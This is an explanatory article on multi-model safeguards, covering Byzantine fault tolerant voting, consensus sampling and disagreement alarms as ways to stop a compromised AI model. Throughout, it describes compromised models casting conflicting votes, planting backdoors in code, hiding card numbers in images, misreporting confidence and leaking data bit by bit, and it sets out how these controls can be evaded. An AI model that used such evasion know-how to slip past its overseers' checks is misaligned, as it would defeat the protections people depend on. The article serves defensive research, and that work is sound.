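A panel of models that is no more accurate than its best member can still be useful if it stops that member from doing something dangerous. Two proposals from 2025 use agreement between models for this purpose. One applies Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that keep a group of computers working correctly when some of them send false messages. The other, consensus sampling, compares how likely several models are to produce an output and releases it only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it.

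### Three models or four to survive one fault

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, recommend giving every critical input to several models and acting only on an output that enough of them support. How many models this takes depends on who counts the votes.

If a trusted voter collects the outputs, the healthy models only have to outnumber the faulty ones. To tolerate *f* faulty models, the system needs *f* + 1 healthy ones, or 2*f* + 1 in total. For example, it needs three models to tolerate one faulty model.

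Without a voter, the models send their votes to each other, and each decides for itself when an action has enough support. A Byzantine model can then send different votes to different recipients. Suppose models A and B are healthy but interpret a blurry image differently, so A votes to brake and B votes to continue. The faulty model C sends A a vote to brake and B a vote to continue. A counts two of three votes for braking and B counts two of three for continuing, so they act on opposite decisions. Requiring all three votes would prevent this, but C could then block every decision by staying silent.

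Let *q* be the number of votes an action needs from *n* models. Because *f* models may stay silent, *q* can't exceed *n* − *f*. Any two groups of *q* models have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. This overlap must be larger than *f*, so that it includes at least one healthy model, which won't vote for two different actions. With *q* = *n* − *f*, the condition becomes *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

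At the minimum of 3*f* + 1 models, an action needs 2*f* + 1 votes. To survive one fault, the system therefore needs four models, and three of them must agree. (deVadoss and Artzt also discuss five models with one fault and suggest acting once three or four agree. Three votes are too few, because two groups of three out of five may have only the faulty model in common.)

For critical decisions, deVadoss and Artzt recommend an established protocol called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. One model, the leader, proposes an output. The others exchange messages about which proposal they received, and they commit to it only when 2*f* + 1 models have confirmed the same one. If the models don't reach agreement under that leader, another model takes over as leader.

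### Two models with the same defect

Suppose four models control a car, and any action needs three votes. If the car should brake for an obstacle but one faulty model votes to continue, the other three can still make it brake. But suppose two models learned from similar photographs and both mistake the obstacle for a plastic bag. The vote is then tied two to two, and the car needs a safe fallback. If an attacker also makes a third model vote to continue, the car drives on, even though the protocol was designed to tolerate one compromised model.

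deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than *f* models. They recommend models with different designs and training data, ideally from different vendors. Their precedent is the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and a fifth had independently written software as a backup.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, add shared mistakes to the calculation. Let *e* be the largest number of non-Byzantine models that would wrongly support the same bad action, and let *u* be the largest number that would fail to support a good one, for example because they reject it or respond too late. The number of votes required must then meet three conditions:

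- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that a bad action can't pass
- *q* > (*n* + *f*)/2, so that two conflicting actions can't both pass
- *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*, so that a good action can pass.

If *e* and *u* are both zero, the smallest possible system again has 3*f* + 1 models. In the car, *f* is 1 and *e* is 2, so no threshold works, because the first condition requires four votes and the third allows at most three. Six models with a threshold of four would be enough, even if one healthy model failed to support a good action. But if the two additional models also mistook the obstacle for a plastic bag, *e* would rise to 4 and the system would fail again.

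He and Yu prove that counting votes can't guarantee a correct decision without an outside check or a known limit on shared mistakes, because the same votes could occur whether or not the action is safe. Operators have to estimate *e* from test cases with known answers, and the estimate applies only to the models and kinds of task they tested. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days and whenever a model changes. The limits of testing that Butler and Finelli described apply when shared mistakes are very rare.

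### What counts as the same answer

Standard protocols check whether outputs are identical, so they treat "Brake for the pedestrian" and "Stop, there is someone ahead" as a disagreement, even though the two mean the same thing to a driver. deVadoss and Artzt suggest matching each output to an action from a fixed list before voting. This works for braking, but it discards the models' reasons.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts. Ten agents, up to two of them faulty, judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and explained their verdicts. A language encoder turned each response into a vector, intended to be at a small angle to those of responses with similar meanings. The protocol treated angles of up to 37° as agreement.

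Honest agents' responses varied too much for distance from their centre to identify attacks reliably. One in ten honest responses was more than 57° from the centre, while attacks that kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning were typically only 33° to 49° away. With the threshold set to reject 5% of honest responses, the encoder caught at most 8% of attacks. A simpler comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80%. Requiring a stricter output format made honest responses about twenty times more alike and attacks easier to distinguish from them.

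Checking the reasons didn't make the verdicts safer. Xu and colleagues found that their protocol decided exactly the same tasks as a vote on the verdict alone, and proved that it can't decide more cases with the same guarantees.

Xu and colleagues also found a way to attack their own protocol. On one claim, five honest agents chose "insufficient" and three chose "support". The two faulty agents also chose "support", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. He and Yu's second condition would also have prevented the attack, because it requires seven votes out of ten.

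### Tests with language models

A protocol may also fail because language models don't follow it well. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Any honest agent's starting number was acceptable, so the task required no knowledge. The groups had up to 50 rounds to exchange proposals and vote to stop.

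Groups of agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs, even with no faulty agents. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Warning the agents that some participants might be malicious also made agreement less likely, although none were malicious. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. When Berdoz and colleagues added faulty agents, success fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on an invalid number.

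Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar test with 15 honest agents, using a 3-billion-parameter model. With two or four faulty agents, well within the 3*f* + 1 limit, the honest agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that a suitable procedure exists but not that a prompted model will follow it. Anand and Pappas then had ordinary code remove the highest and lowest proposals before the agents read them, much like the trimmed mean in federated learning. Agreement rose to between 90% and 100%.

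Each of these percentages comes from only ten runs, and the faulty agents had instructions to push toward the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stayed within the honest range could evade it. The results still suggest having ordinary code run the protocol and using the models only to supply answers.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, change how the group chooses its answer. They object to protocols with a leader because several faulty leaders in a row cause long delays, and because a majority may accept a leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one. In their system, some models write answers in parallel and others score them. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which is reliable as long as most of the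 scoring models are honest.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) instead proposes giving more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that a malicious agent can misreport its confidence. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents may also change their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so an agreement may not last.

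### Consensus sampling

Some harmful outputs look harmless. A program may contain a security hole that no reviewer can find, and an image may hide a secret message without any visible change. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares the models' probabilities of producing an output instead of inspecting it. A model that plants a message in an image is far more likely to produce that exact image than an ordinary model is. In a talk of the same title, Adam Kalai (2025) explained that people could not make this comparison because nobody can say how likely they were to draw a particular picture of a cat.

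The operator has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the system picks a model at random, generates an output and asks every model how likely it was to produce that output. It then releases the output with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

If the system rejects the output, it tries again. After *R* rejections it abstains.

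With two models and *s* = 1, the top of the fraction is simply the lower of the two probabilities. Suppose A is safe and B often inserts a backdoor:

| Output | Probability under A | Probability under B | Chance of passing | Released per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program 1 | 70% | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| Ordinary program 2 | 30% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Program with backdoor | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |

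Program 2 always passes because both models are equally likely to write it. The backdoor almost never passes because only B is likely to write it. The backdoor would pass every time if A were also 50% likely to write it.

The last column equals the lower of the two probabilities in each row. This follows from the rule, because an output comes up with the average of the two probabilities, and the rule then divides by that average. In one round, the system is therefore never more likely to release an unsafe output than the safer model would be to produce one. Over *R* rounds,

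chance of an unsafe output ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models.

With five rounds, the backdoor gets through at most 0.0005% of the time, compared with 25% if the operator picked a model at random and used its output. The operator doesn't have to define or recognise unsafe outputs, but at least *s* models must be safe for the request, and their risk must be tiny. Kalai remarked that attackers might get harmful answers from today's models perhaps 5% of the time, and a limit of ten times that risk is useless. He considers the method better suited to hidden messages and planted security holes, which a safe model should almost never produce.

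### How often consensus sampling abstains

The safety guarantee holds whether or not the safe models resemble each other, but the system is useful only if they do. If *Z* is the chance that a round releases an output, the system abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)ᴿ when it is allowed R rounds. In the example, *Z* is 50%, so the system abstains half of the time with one round and about 3% of the time with five. If A and B had no possible outputs in common, the system would always abstain.

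A compromised minority can't make the system always abstain when most of the models are safe and overlap. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of three models are safe and their probabilities overlap by 20%. The system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50. But with 50 rounds, the risk can be up to 50 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can have both less abstention and lower worst-case risk.

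A test of consensus sampling used 30 image requests and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would have released such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, though with only 30 requests the true rate could still be as high as 12%. The method abstained on 37% of requests with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

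These abstention rates are a best case because both safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained models may overlap very little, especially in long outputs. Suppose two models make a series of small two-way style choices, and one picks the first option 50% of the time while the other picks it 52% of the time. Their output distributions overlap by 87% over 64 choices, but by only 11% over 6,400.

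Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation and treat it as the next research problem. Short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, already overlap more. For longer answers, they suggest that large models could give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text.

The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that with *R* rounds, a compromised model can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits per answer, which is 2 bits for three rounds. The card numbers in their experiment took 67 bits, so after 34 answers the limit no longer rules out a complete leak.

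### Disagreement as an alarm

An operator can treat any disagreement as a warning and send the case to a person. Suppose three models answer 10,000 yes-or-no requests, and each is wrong on 5% of them. The table compares a majority vote with a rule that requires unanimity, first with independent errors and then with 200 requests that defeat all three models:

| | Independent errors | 200 requests defeat all three |
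|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers released by majority | 73 | 227 |
| Wrong answers released under unanimity | 1 | 200 |
| Cases sent to people under unanimity | 1,425 | 872 |

Reviewers who always find the right answer prevent 72 of the majority's mistakes by checking 1,425 cases when errors are independent, but only 27 by checking 872 cases when errors are shared. An operator who judged the system by its number of alarms would think it had improved, although with shared errors it releases 200 unanimous wrong answers instead of one.

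A majority vote can also override a correct warning. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four out of five models in a car classify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. They use this to show the system overriding a faulty model, but the vote would be the same if the fifth model were right. If the car slowed down whenever any model reported a person, as under the affirmative rule for object detectors, it would avoid hitting the person in that case but would brake needlessly more often. deVadoss and Artzt mention a common compromise, in which two out of three detectors must report a hazard.

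### Cost, delay and workload

Tolerating one Byzantine fault without a trusted voter takes about four times the computing power of a single model, plus time for the models to exchange messages. If the system waits for every answer, it can be no faster than its slowest model. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that this may be impractical for very large models or fast decisions, but consider it acceptable where safety is paramount, as in spacecraft and medical devices. When time is short, they suggest a simpler two-out-of-three vote. Consensus sampling requires extra computation in each round to generate a new output and get its probability from each model.

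Requiring unanimity also lets one broken model overwhelm the reviewers. If one of the three models always contradicted the other two, all 10,000 requests would go to human review. A Byzantine protocol with four models would keep working despite one broken model, as long as the other three agreed.

deVadoss and Artzt point out that people can't review split-second decisions at all. For other decisions, they suggest requiring unanimity only for extremely sensitive actions and letting a majority decide routine ones. If 5% of the requests in the table were that sensitive, reviewers would receive about 44 cases instead of 872 when errors are shared. About ten of the 200 shared mistakes would fall among the sensitive requests, and the reviewers would see none of them.
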